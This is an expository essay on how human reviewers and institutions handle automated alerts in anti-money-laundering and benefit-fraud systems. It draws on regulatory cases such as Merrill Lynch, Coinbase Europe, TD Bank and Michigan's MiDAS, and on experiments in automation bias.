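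Habitual dismissal is also most tempting and most dangerous with benign triggers. An analyst who has seen the same backup program set off the same alarm fifty times can reasonably close the next alert in seconds, but an intruder who imitates the program could escape notice as a result. The study can't show how often this happens, because it relied on people's accounts of their work and did not measure what they missed.

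### When the institution does the ignoring

Analysts dismiss alerts one at a time, but an institution can ignore thousands through a single decision about staffing or a cut-off. American regulators have described several ways this happens. Their published orders cover firms with compliance failures, so they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is, but they contain details that no outside researcher could obtain.

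A bank can cap the number of alerts that its monitoring software produces, which leaves examiners without a backlog of unreviewed alerts to count. U.S. Bank set such a cap and still had too few people to review the alerts. FinCEN later fined a former executive personally. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Penalizes Individual Banker for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Program Failures* recounts the warnings that this executive received. In 2009 a compliance officer sent a memo saying that the bank was investigating too few alerts. In 2010 another warned that staffing was "dangerously thin", although suspicious activity reports and police inquiries had both increased.

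A second method is to let alerts through but leave those below a set score unread. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) describes this method at Merrill Lynch, which relied on the monitoring program of its parent, Bank of America. Software called Event Processor grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. According to the SEC, the American securities regulator, the alerts came from employee referrals and automated monitors. Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more.

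A cut-off like this can be sensible when a bank has more alerts than its analysts can review. But Merrill's own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below 20 would have led to suspicious activity reports if anyone had investigated them. The two firms did not change the cut-off until December 2023. They then reviewed groups that nobody had investigated and filed numerous reports. The SEC found that Merrill had failed to file hundreds of reports over more than four years, on activity that included cash transactions apparently structured to stay under the reporting limit. Merrill paid $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings.

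The firm's handling of alerts below the cut-off is hard to call fatigue, since no analyst ever saw them. It was also a poor adjustment to low precision, because the firm had measured what it was missing and still did not change the cut-off.

Automatic closure has the same effect. The law firm Willkie (2026) describes an order from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, against a New York bank with a fast-growing payments business. The bank's triage system "auto-closed a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", and the OCC found that some of the closed alerts deserved further review. That finding matters more than the percentage, because a high closure rate alone doesn't show error, whether a machine or a doctor closes the alerts.

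Alerts pile up if an institution neither caps them nor closes them automatically. Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* links the understaffed compliance team at Shinhan, a Korean-owned bank in the United States, to a sizable backlog and late suspicious activity reports. The legal deadline for filing these reports does little to prevent backlogs, because it starts only when a review finds the activity suspicious.

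The largest recent case mainly concerns late reporting. In October 2026 the US Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America. *Treasury Hits Bank of America With $1.21 Billion in AML and Sanctions* (2026) reproduces the main findings, including that the bank failed to report over $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time. The bank admitted wilful violations. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against the bank explains that "wilful" in this branch of law can mean reckless as well as intentional. The order covers conduct from January 2018 to July 2025.

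A report can be late because an alert sat in a queue or because the transaction never raised one, and the $5 billion figure does not separate the two. Akiva, in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties*, reports a finding that the bank left suspicious transactions uninvestigated for extended periods, which suggests that waiting was part of the problem. The Treasury also blamed the monitoring system, which failed to check trillions of dollars in transactions properly, so slow reviewers cannot account for all of the late reports.

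The case against UBS Financial Services, the American brokerage of the Swiss bank UBS, gives more detail on how people handled individual alerts. FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on the firm in 2026. Much of the case concerns foreign-currency transfers that the firm never monitored adequately and weak checks on wealthy customers. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) also describes alerts that staff received but did not handle properly between 2019 and 2023. The firm admitted the facts.

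Until March 2021, the firm monitored foreign-currency transfers through its commodities accounts with a report that staff assembled by hand. They queried four systems, copied the results into a spreadsheet and ran code to find transfers that met the alert conditions. The firm ran the report quarterly at best, and two runs covered nearly all of 2019. Alerts therefore arrived in large batches, and the firm could clear the backlogs only after hiring and training more people. A senior executive insisted that the firm either stop such transfers or run the report monthly, but the firm never made the change. It blamed part of the delay in replacing the report with an automated system on the high volume of alerts that the new system produced during calibration.

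Some escalated alerts formally went through every stage of review without being properly investigated. In late 2020 the firm began re-examining transactions that an error in the spreadsheet code had kept out of earlier alerts. One alert was escalated mainly because the firm did not know who had sent certain transfers to a Venezuelan financial institution. The investigator asked the local branch, got no answer, noted that the account was high-risk and never found out who the sender was. Another was escalated over concern that money was merely passing through a Mexican customer's account, but the investigator did no meaningful analysis of whether it was. The re-examination led to no suspicious activity reports.

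The firm also had an informal cap on how many articles staff read when they searched for bad news about customers. A periodic check on accounts owned by a Russian oligarch returned more than 150 articles, and staff reviewed only the first 25. These were search results, not transaction alerts, but reviewers often handle long alert queues the same way. Reading only the first 25 might be defensible if the most serious articles came first, but FinCEN mentions no such ranking.

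Reviewers can miss other problems when they look only for an explanation of the alert. One customer had opened his account as a professor living in the United States, and the firm rated him low-risk. He moved to Russia in 2013 to join a state-backed university, and between 2014 and 2022 he received more than $2 million from his own account at a Russian bank branch. Two of the transfers triggered alerts because they involved Russia. Reviewers found public reports of his job at the university, accepted the job as the explanation and closed the alerts without further investigation. Those reports contradicted the firm's file, which still listed him as living and working in the United States. Nobody corrected the file until a review of Russian customers in 2022, after which the firm filed a suspicious activity report.

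The other dismissals concerned the hand-made report, which was so untidy that it sometimes included transfers from accounts it was not supposed to cover. Staff closed these alerts without investigation as "generated in error" or "not in scope of the manual control". They were right under the report's own terms, but nobody asked whether anything else was monitoring those transfers adequately, and nothing was. The automated system for those accounts checked only the dollar side of each transaction and could not identify the other party. FinCEN had already pointed out this gap in 2018, and it remained until at least March 2021.

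## False alerts that reviewers accept

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and act on a false alert. Suppose the nurse in the first example inherited the $62,000, and the only proof is a lawyer's letter that the bank has never seen. Neither the analyst nor the investigator finds an explanation, so the bank reports her to the authorities and perhaps closes her account. The alert was false because she broke no rule, though the bank may have followed the law, which requires only reasonable suspicion.

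### A small error rate and many innocent people

In the running example, the bank's analysts receive 14,985 false alerts and 800 true ones. If they accept 5% of the false alerts (749) and 70% of the true ones (560), they send 1,309 reports, 57% of which concern innocent people.

These analysts do well by most measures. They decide 94% of alerts correctly, and their review raises the share of real violations from 5% in the queue to 43% in the reports. But there are almost 19 false alerts for every true one, so the small share of false alerts they accept outnumbers the large share of true ones. The table shows how the reports change if analysts accept a different share of the false alerts but still accept 560 true ones.

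| False alerts wrongly accepted | Reports on innocent people | Reports on violations | Innocent share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 60 | 560 | 10% |
| 2% | 300 | 560 | 35% |
| 5% | 749 | 560 | 57% |
| 8% | 1,199 | 560 | 68% |

Recognising more of the true alerts would help little. If the analysts accepted all 800 true alerts and still accepted 5% of the false ones, 48% of the reports would be about innocent people.

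The harm from a false alert that a reviewer accepts depends on what the bank does next. Freezing the customer's account can make them miss a rent payment within days, but filing a report that the police never open may do them no harm.

### Why reviewers follow a false alert

Reviewers show automation bias when they agree with a system despite having better evidence, or without looking for better evidence they could easily get. If 95% of the system's alerts are right, a reviewer with no other evidence should usually agree, and doing so is not automation bias.

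Reviewers may rely on an AI's alerts without noticing it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but relied on it anyway. A bank that asks its analysts whether they trust the monitor may therefore get a misleading answer.

Level-1 analysts see about twenty alerts for every real violation, so they probably don't trust the monitor blindly. Investigators seem more at risk of accepting a false alert. By the time an alert reaches them, the monitor has flagged it and a colleague has judged it suspicious, and they may overestimate how much the colleague checked.

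A reviewer may also look for evidence that fits the flag. Suppose the reviewer checks 20 features of an account, such as cash use, foreign payments and night-time transfers, and each looks odd in 5% of innocent accounts. If the features are independent, 64% of innocent accounts will look odd in at least one way (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reviewer who already suspects the customer will find something to write down in most files, and the more months of history they read, the more they will find. Extra work protects the customer only if the reviewer also asks how often innocent accounts have the same odd features.

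Time pressure makes people check less. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) cites several studies in which people with heavier workloads cross-checked automated advice less. The mistake they make depends on which decision is quicker. A bank analyst can close an alert with a stock sentence but has to write an account of the facts to file a report, so time pressure mostly favours dismissing alerts. It favours accepting them if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing needs a justification.

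Douer and Meyer's rule is based on the harm that each mistake does, but reviewers may instead consider how each mistake would affect them personally. An analyst who clears a man later convicted of money laundering may have to explain the decision to a regulator, whereas an innocent customer who never learns of a report can't complain about it. If wrongly clearing a customer would harm the analyst more than 19 times as much as wrongly reporting one, accepting every alert is safest for the analyst, even at 5% precision. Some bank staff do file doubtful reports to protect themselves. Analysts with daily targets have the opposite incentive, which may be why the same bank can have analysts who dismiss too much and investigators who report too much.

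### Experiments on video advertisements and chocolate bars

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, November 2026) reports how reviewers responded to AI findings about AI-generated advertisements. This is commercial quality control, where a false alert harms no one, but the arrangement resembles a compliance queue. A model called the product judge checked each scene against the catalogue photos and flagged anything that looked wrong with the product, such as an extra pocket or a garbled label. Five reviewers then had to accept or reject every finding across 120 advertisements with 562 scenes.

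The reviewers accepted 75% of the product findings. In a separate test, people labelled 120 scenes without seeing the judge's output. The judge flagged 56 of those scenes and was right about 26, a precision of 0.46. The reviewers therefore seem to have approved many false findings.

Agarwaal and colleagues reply that the two figures need not conflict. Precision rises with the share of scenes that are defective, and the reviewed advertisements probably contained more defects, since the judge flagged 70% of their scenes against 47% in the blind test. In the blind test, the judge flagged 26 of 29 defective scenes and 30 of 91 clean ones. If those rates held for the reviewed advertisements, a 70% flag rate would mean that about 65% of the scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags would then have been a little too strict. But the rates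 may not hold, partly because the blind test left out 26 scenes on which the labellers disagreed, which were probably harder to judge.

Another part of the study suggests instead that reviewers accepted many false flags. Two reviewers went through 60 of the advertisements with the findings hidden and marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes on average. With findings on screen, the majority of reviewers had marked 58%. One person who reviewed them both ways, two weeks apart, marked 57% with findings and 19% without. If 26% is close to the truth, at most about 37% of the flags can have been right, because 70% of scenes were flagged.

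Fatigue can't explain most of the gap. The person who reviewed the advertisements both with and without the findings did tire without them, marking 25% of scenes in the first 20 advertisements and 12% in the last 20, but had marked 61% of scenes in the same first 20 when the findings were visible. Haste doesn't explain the gap either, because even the reviews without findings that took at least 4.1 minutes marked only 35% of scenes, against 65% for the majority on the same advertisements. So either people overlook subtle defects until someone points them out, or they see defects because a machine has reported them. Agarwaal and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the acceptance is over-trust. Finding out would require blind labels for the reviewed scenes.

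The reviewers did reject 153 of 187 flags from another model that checked for mispronounced words, perhaps because anyone can replay a word and hear whether it is right. It is harder to judge how much a generated suitcase can differ from its photograph before it counts as wrong.

Müller and colleagues found that people accepted false alarms much less often. In two experiments, each with 30 participants, people inspected images of chocolate moulds holding 81 bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. In trials with AI support, a simulated system first indicated whether the mould was faulty, and in half of these trials it also drew a box around the supposed fault. When the AI wrongly classified an intact mould as faulty, participants agreed about 8% of the time. They wrongly judged about 2% of intact moulds faulty when the AI had classified them correctly.

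Müller and colleagues attribute this to a clear standard. Any deviation in the chocolate was a fault, so participants only had to check whether there was one, not judge whether it was serious enough. In earlier experiments where people did follow false alarms, they had to tell targets from similar-looking objects, such as people from trees in a military scene.

The second experiment is some evidence against this explanation, which would lead us to expect people to accept false alarms when faults are hard to spot. It used only the faults that were hardest to see, and participants could no longer call up a picture of an intact mould. Their errors on faults that the AI had missed rose from 25% to 47%, but they still agreed with only 8% of the false alarms. However, the researchers had also made all the bars identical, which removed harmless irregularities that someone might have mistaken for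 a fault, so the standard became clearer as the task became harder. The idea that a clear standard protects people is plausible and fits the pronunciation flags, but neither experiment tested it directly, because neither included doubtful faults.

Even a clear standard would not solve the problem in a bank. If analysts accepted 8% of the false alerts in the running example, 68% of their reports would concern innocent people. Individual analysts may also differ widely from the average. In the chocolate experiments, individual rates varied so much that a few participants probably made most of the mistakes. A bank would want to identify any such analysts.

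Some bank alerts can be checked against a fairly clear standard. If a customer shares a name with a person on a sanctions list but was born thirty years later, the analyst can resolve the alert with one document. There is no comparable test for whether activity is "suspicious" or whether someone lied on purpose, the central issue in two public benefits cases.

### Michigan: fraud findings by computer

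Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently. Between October 2013 and August 2015, a case could go from the first flag to the seizure of wages without any human decision.

*Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a lawsuit by five claimants, describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't match. If the claimant failed to answer within 10 days, or 14 by post, it recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when they also said that any false information was unintentional. The program had no means of judging intent. It then sent notices, demanded repayment and a penalty, and took tax refunds and wages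 from those who didn't pay. Patti Jo Cahoo's bill was $34,475, of which $7,095 was for benefits and the rest was a penalty.

Another opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in the same litigation describes one source of false flags. The system divided a person's income for a quarter equally among its weeks. A person might earn $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and truthfully report no income after that. The system would assign $500 to each week, so the person would seem to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment.

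The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate results for cases the computer decided alone and cases it passed to an investigator. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed | Findings reversed |
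|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

The error rate was roughly half as high when a person was involved, but people still let through almost ten thousand findings that did not hold up on a second review. The lower rate may not be entirely due to human involvement, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random and may have given them the stronger ones.

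It is also unclear how much the staff did. An earlier press release, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), mentions only "some level of staff involvement". According to the court, staff who decided cases could use the same logic trees as the computer, so a person who followed them would find fraud whenever a questionnaire went unanswered. In one claimant's file, a staff member had opened the cases, but the decisions appear in the log under "batch", the label for automatic steps. They went through within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness who reviewed the file still attributed the findings to an examiner.

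Some staff had apparently hesitated to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh, and the state's consultants advised the agency to reverse that culture. They proposed that an examiner review each decision the system recommended, and that a manager approve any decision that went against it. A person would have reviewed every case, but agreeing with the computer would have been easier than disagreeing.

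Most of the errors were about intent. According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't tried to cheat. MiDAS often flagged claims that did have a problem, so an investigator who checked only for an overpayment would have confirmed the flag. The accusation of fraud, which brought the penalties, required evidence of intent that the wage records didn't contain.

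### The Netherlands: fraud findings by officials

Dutch officials reviewed flagged files, but the Tax Authority still wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 people as deliberate fraudsters over childcare benefits, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023). About 583,000 households receive the benefit, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority.

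Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses parliamentary documents and the data protection authority's findings to reconstruct how Dutch authorities checked benefit applications. Amnesty is a campaigning organisation, but these sources are official. From 2013, a model scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, adjusting itself as it processed cases. Not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. A high score immediately suspended the family's payments, and an official then examined the file.

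The official could not see what had produced the score, so they could not check the model's reasoning. They could only search the file for something wrong, and under the rules almost any fault counted. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract or a parent had paid their contribution late, the authority could reclaim all the benefits it had paid and stop future ones. Officials could label a parent a fraudster even for a minor error. The authority also had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to find fraud rather than honest error.

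If a parent already labelled a fraudster had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the authority added another label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", without checking. That label barred the parent from repaying in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they were more likely to exceed these amounts.

Reviewers therefore seem to have given the accusation official authority and documented a fault in the file, but done little to test the accusation independently. The model had predicted that an application might be inaccurate, so an official who found an inaccuracy could feel that the prediction had come true, even though a forgotten signature is not evidence of fraud. Michigan's logic tree likewise inferred intent from error. A bank investigator would make the same mistake by confirming that $62,000 reached the nurse's account and treating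 that as confirmation of the suspicion.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. Amnesty International lists harsh laws, rigid interpretations of them and ruthless debt collection among the others. These would have ruined some families however the authority had chosen which files to review. Better reviewers could not have prevented all of this harm, because even an official who recognized a parent's mistake as innocent had to work under rules that punished innocent mistakes.

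### What appeals and corrections reveal

An organisation can miss nearly all of its wrongly accepted alerts if it relies on appeals to find them or treats a low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy. In Michigan, people resolved 4,955 fraud cases through appeals, about 7% of the total, and did not appeal the other 62,784. When the agency reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed about 44,000, or 70%.

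Many people did not appeal because they didn't know there was anything to appeal. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) tells of Teddy Broe, who explained that the notices went to an online account he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency took his tax refunds and at first rejected his appeal as too late, then decided in his favour and returned the money. Grant Bauserman did protest in time against a demand for $19,910. The agency still took his tax refund, and only afterwards concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits all along. (Claimants were not always blameless. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, and another claimant in her case conceded that she had misreported her wages.)

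In the year to September 2016, appeal judges changed 41% of the agency decisions that people contested. Those decisions covered all kinds of cases, and people often contested them with facts the agency had never seen, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for decisions that no one contested.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic decisions stopped. Michigan has also banned fraud findings that rest solely on discrepancies found by a computer. The 44% reversal rate among cases that went to an investigator suggests this ban alone may not be enough.

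Dutch parents knew that their payments had stopped, but when they asked what was wrong or which document was missing, the authority often wouldn't tell them. This made the accusations hard to rebut. Parents still objected, and in November 2019 the authority stopped using the model because it needed the staff for a growing backlog of objections and complaints, according to a government letter published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the state's official publication service. The authority shut the model down for good in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection law.

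Efforts to correct false alerts can also compensate people who were never wrongly accused. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports on an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which found that the Ministry of Finance had paid €30,000 or more to each of at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims, despite warnings from officials. The number of parents compensated therefore overstates how many the authority wrongly accused, whereas the number of appeals in Michigan understated how many people were wrongly accused there.

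Banks get even less correction than these agencies did. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them, so an innocent customer has nothing to appeal against unless the bank also does something visible, such as closing the account. The bank's statistics won't show the mistake either, because they are based on the investigators' judgements. In the running example, the bank would record all 1,309 reported alerts as correct and calculate a precision of 8.3%, although the real figure is 5.1%. It would then train its next classifier on 749 innocent transactions labelled as laundering, and the new monitor would probably flag more transactions like them.

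## Violations the system misses

When the system misses a violation, it leaves no file that someone could reopen, as a false alert would. Suppose a thief had sent the nurse her $62,000 and was paying her to pass it on. If she normally receives $6,500 a month, a rule that flags transfers above ten times her usual monthly income raises no alert, because $62,000 is below the $65,000 threshold. No analyst reviews her account, and the bank's figures for the week look the same as if she had inherited the money.

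In the running example, 200 of the 984,215 transactions without an alert are violations the system missed. People can respond to a miss only if they learn of it in some other way, which may take years or never happen.

### Relying on silence

Assuming that a transaction without an alert is innocent is nearly always correct. In the running example, 99.98% of these transactions are innocent, but this is mostly because 99.9% of all transactions are. If the monitor broke down and raised no alerts, someone who made this assumption would still be right 99.9% of the time. Among 1,000 transactions without an alert, they would overlook one violation on average with the broken monitor and 0.2 with the working one. Nobody would notice that difference in daily work, even if every violation eventually came to light.

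Banks also organise the work in a way that relies on the monitor. Analysts receive only the transactions that raised an alert, so an analyst who suspects that the monitor has missed violations has no other transactions to review. Staff who might notice something themselves, such as cashiers or account managers, may assume that the software would have caught anything serious.

Experiments suggest that people check less themselves when an aid seldom misses anything. In the fault-monitoring study by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, students relied less on the absence of an alert when the aid missed faults. In the chocolate-mould experiments, participants overlooked between a quarter and almost half of the faults that the AI had missed. They would have missed some of those faults without the AI too, so the figures are only an upper limit on the harm from relying on it.

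Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites two other relevant results. In one fault-detection task, the AI sometimes missed a fault and highlighted a sound area at the same time, which did more harm than the two mistakes did separately. The same could happen at a bank if a false alert on one payment drew the analyst's attention away from a criminal payment on the same account. The second result is that a detector's mistakes can lower people's performance without lowering their trust in it, which is another reason not to judge a monitor by asking staff whether they trust it.

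### Why people judge some misses more harshly

Müller's own experiments examined what people think of a system when they can see what it missed. In the first, 33 participants looked at sequences of ten pictures of railway tracks with people nearby. A simulated AI had highlighted the people it detected, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how well it had done its job. They had learned from a video that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger.

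| What the AI did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Detected everyone | 95.0 |
| Missed someone who was hard to see | 66.2 |
| Missed someone in plain sight | 53.9 |

Participants made only a small allowance for how hard the missed person was to see. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the AI's score by about 29 points, to about 70, and missing someone obvious lowered it by only another 12.

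Danger affected ratings far more. When the AI missed a person who was hard to see, ratings averaged 81.9 if the person was away from the tracks and more than 80 metres from the train, but 36.3 if they were in the train's path and less than 40 metres away. Participants marked the AI down for failing to recognise danger, even though they knew it couldn't.

They were also more forgiving of brief lapses. They scored the AI higher when it lost a person in two of the ten pictures than when it did so in three, but losing the person in more than three made no clear difference.

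A second experiment added false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest with nobody in it. Participants gave these an average rating of 78.8, against 65.3 for misses. Danger explains much of this gap. When Müller compared only mistakes outside the train's path, misses scored lower than false alarms only if they were close to the train. Rice and McCarley found that false alarms harmed performance more than misses did with baggage images, but their study differs from Müller's in two ways. Müller's participants saw each original picture next to the AI's version, so they could easily see both kinds of mistake, and they were rating the AI, not doing a job with its help. People may consider misses worse even if false alarms harm their performance more.

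Compliance managers might judge misses in the same way, though nobody in these experiments worked in compliance. Suppose a sanctions filter fails to match one unusual spelling and lets through two payments, one for shoes and one for missile parts. The filter checks only names, not what payments are for, so the two misses are equally good evidence that it needs repair. A manager who reacts like Müller's participants would dismiss the miss involving shoes but order an overhaul after the one involving missile parts.

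### Coinbase Europe: a software fault and a slow review

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) traces one set of misses at a firm from a software fault to the last late report, and the firm accepted the facts.

Coinbase Europe, based in Ireland, serves cryptocurrency customers in Europe and elsewhere, and its American sister company Coinbase Inc. ran its monitoring. Five of the monitor's 21 rules compared the blockchain addresses in a transaction, which work somewhat like account numbers, with lists of addresses suspected of links to high-risk activity. Three configuration faults caused the software to miss some transactions involving listed addresses.

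The faults had existed since the rules went into use in October 2020, so the number of alerts never dropped in a way that could have revealed them. Coinbase Inc. found the first fault in August 2021 and the other two in April 2022, during a review by an outside firm. It fixed each for future transactions within about three weeks.

By then, the five rules had failed to screen 30,442,437 transactions properly since April 2021, when Irish anti-money-laundering law began to apply to the firm. These were worth about €176 billion and made up 31% of the firm's transactions in that period. The other 16 rules worked as designed, so the transactions still got some monitoring.

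Coinbase Inc. then ran the corrected rules on the past transactions. The rules flagged 255,125 transactions for further analysis, of which 184,790 needed review. The review eventually led to 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about one for every 68 transactions reviewed. The reports included suspicions of drug trafficking, ransomware and child sexual exploitation, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). The central bank could not say whether any of the transactions had led to a criminal offence.

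The software was at fault for only the first of these four stages.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty rules in use while the law applied | April 2021 to April 2022 | 12 months |
| Running the corrected rules on past transactions | April to August 2022 | 4 months |
| Flagged transactions waiting for a reviewer | August 2022 to May 2023 | 9 months |
| People reviewing them | May 2023 to March 2025 | 22 months |

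In August 2022 the missed suspicious transactions became alerts, but nobody was working on them. Better testing could have shortened the time the transactions went undetected. Most of the remaining delay depended on how many people the company assigned and how urgently it treated the work. The rerun finished later than planned because the group decided in June 2022 to put other regulatory problems at Coinbase Inc. first. Some reports reached the authorities more than three years after the transaction, and customers whose accounts the firm later closed kept access to its services in the meantime.

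Coinbase Europe was legally responsible for the monitoring but learned of the fault slowly. In November 2022 its senior staff attended a group meeting where a line in a presentation mentioned the review. In February 2023 Coinbase Inc. sent a detailed description as an attachment to another request, and Coinbase Europe asked no questions. Its senior managers knew about the problem by May 2023 but did not tell their board or the central bank.

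The problem was easier to overlook because the firm also had a backlog of ordinary alerts, caused by a surge in customers. It had disclosed this backlog to the central bank when it applied for registration in 2022, and the board received updates on it. In October 2023 the board heard that the firm had cleared the backlog, which would "give the Central Bank comfort that we are complying" with the law. Eight days later a senior manager told the board about the 30 million transactions. The firm notified the central bank on 21 November.

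The central bank counted that delay against the firm and fined it €21.5 million, after a 30% discount for settling. It also explained that reviewing transactions late because of extra customers carries a different risk from a fault that stops the monitor from checking for activity the firm itself calls high-risk. The firm had disclosed its review queue, which it could count, and the central bank relied partly on the firm's assurances about that queue when it approved the registration.

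### TD Bank: leaving transactions out by choice

TD Bank missed suspicious activity because it had chosen not to monitor most of its transactions. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, the bank intentionally left out all domestic transfers through ACH, the clearing network that carries American wages and bills. It also left out most cheques and many other types of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, this left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored, or about $18.3 trillion. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023, one of them with the help of five employees. The bank pleaded guilty in October 2024.

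A better model or a lower threshold would not have caught violations in transactions that never reached the monitor. If violations were spread evenly across the bank's transaction volume, a monitor that caught 80% of the violations in the 8% of volume it checked would have caught only 6.4% of the total. The unchecked transactions would not have affected its precision, so the bank could not have discovered the gap by studying its alerts.

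FinCEN's order against the bank describes how the gap lasted so long. The bank neither admitted nor denied the parts of this account that go beyond its guilty plea. In 2012 staff noticed that the bank monitored almost no domestic ACH transfers and proposed a rule to cover them, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 stated that there was no such monitoring. Later assessments wrongly listed ACH as covered, although the monitor checked only international transfers, a small part of the total. Nobody tested which types of transaction reached the monitor, so readers of those assessments had reason to take the absence of alerts as a sign that there was no suspicious activity.

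When a regulator identified the gap, the bank replied that it had historically rated these transfers as low-risk. It later could not find any record of that analysis. In 2017 it had put them in a high-risk group, and a year later it lowered the rating to medium without documenting why.

Transactions that did reach the monitor could still be checked against rules that were unlikely to flag them. The bank launched the payment service Zelle in 2017, and from 2020 it ran Zelle payments through rules designed for wire transfers. One rule could produce an alert only if at least $10,000 arrived within five business days, but Zelle limited transactions to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in any 30 days. The bank expected fewer than ten alerts a month from these rules. It still repeatedly cited the rules to a regulator as examples of its Zelle monitoring, without giving the thresholds.

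Coinbase's fault was accidental, and the company fixed it soon after finding it, whereas TD's managers knew about important gaps for years. The two failures would have looked alike from the outside, since neither company's system produced the alerts it should have.

### American Express: attention to the wrong products

American Express's bank seems to have missed suspicious activity partly because it misjudged where its risks were. In October 2026 the OCC fined the bank $350 million, and the Federal Reserve Board (2026) took action against its parent company. According to BNN Bloomberg's *American Express fined US$350M for insufficient anti-money laundering program* (2026), the OCC found that the bank had failed to identify, evaluate and sufficiently report about $13 billion in suspicious activity over the past decade. American Express neither admitted nor denied the findings.

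*OCC Fines American Express National Bank $350 Million Over Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, the bank focused its risk assessment on deposit accounts, a fairly narrow part of its business, and paid too little attention to its much larger credit and charge card operations. The suspected activity was trade-based laundering, in which criminals disguise money as payment for goods or services. Rules designed for deposits could work perfectly and still miss a sham card purchase. The bank's independent testing, which might have exposed the mismatch, was also weak.

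The $13 billion doesn't measure how much the system missed. It is suspected activity, not proven laundering, and it includes both transactions that the bank never identified and others that it identified but handled badly. Some of the problems probably arose after the monitor had generated alerts. Bureaucracy Times' *American Express Hit With $350 Million Penalty* (2026) reports that the OCC also required changes to how the bank ranks alerts, suppresses them and removes duplicates.

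### Ways to look for misses

Testers can check a monitor by planting a violation. For example, they can send an invented payment through the same feed as real ones, addressed to a name on a sanctions list, and see whether an alert appears. A planted payment of each type would have exposed the missing ACH transfers at TD Bank. At Coinbase, a planted transaction would have exposed the faults only if it was of an affected type. The group named its review after ERC-20, a technical standard for crypto tokens, which suggests that the faults concerned those tokens and that a test with bitcoin might have passed. Planted cases also can't test for laundering methods that the tester hasn't thought of.

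Another test is to apply a rule independently to a random sample of past transactions. This finds broken rules more easily than crimes because far more transactions match a rule than break the law. At Coinbase, the affected transactions were 31% of the total, and the corrected rules flagged 0.6% of them for review. A random sample of 1,000 transactions from that year would therefore have contained about two that the rules should have flagged. A tester who checked such a sample with a separate address-matching tool would have had about an 85% chance of finding at least one.

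Tips from staff can reveal missed violations that no planted test would. In 2021 an employee at TD Bank referred transactions that might involve human trafficking. The analyst who investigated found that many of the accounts used Zelle and similar services, and that the monitor had raised no alerts on this activity. The analyst sent a senior manager examples of Zelle "activity that we are missing". The bank had first received a request for a rule on rapid Zelle payments in October 2020, and it introduced one in February 2023.

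Police inquiries can also prompt a bank to report suspicious activity it had not reported, though the bank may report only part of it. One TD customer, supposedly a heating and air-conditioning company, had told the bank that its annual sales were at most $500,000. The customer moved more than $3.5 million in nine months and bought hundreds of airline tickets to high-risk countries, but the bank reported this only after law enforcement contacted it. In another case, investors in a fraudulent property business moved more than $300 million through the bank. An inquiry in 2021 prompted the bank's first reports, but these covered only about 1% of the suspicious activity, and the bank did not report most of the rest until 2024.

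A bank can roughly test its monitor by counting how many of the customers the police ask about had already triggered an alert. It should leave out customers it had reported itself. The police may be asking about them because of that report, and including them would make the monitor look better than it is.

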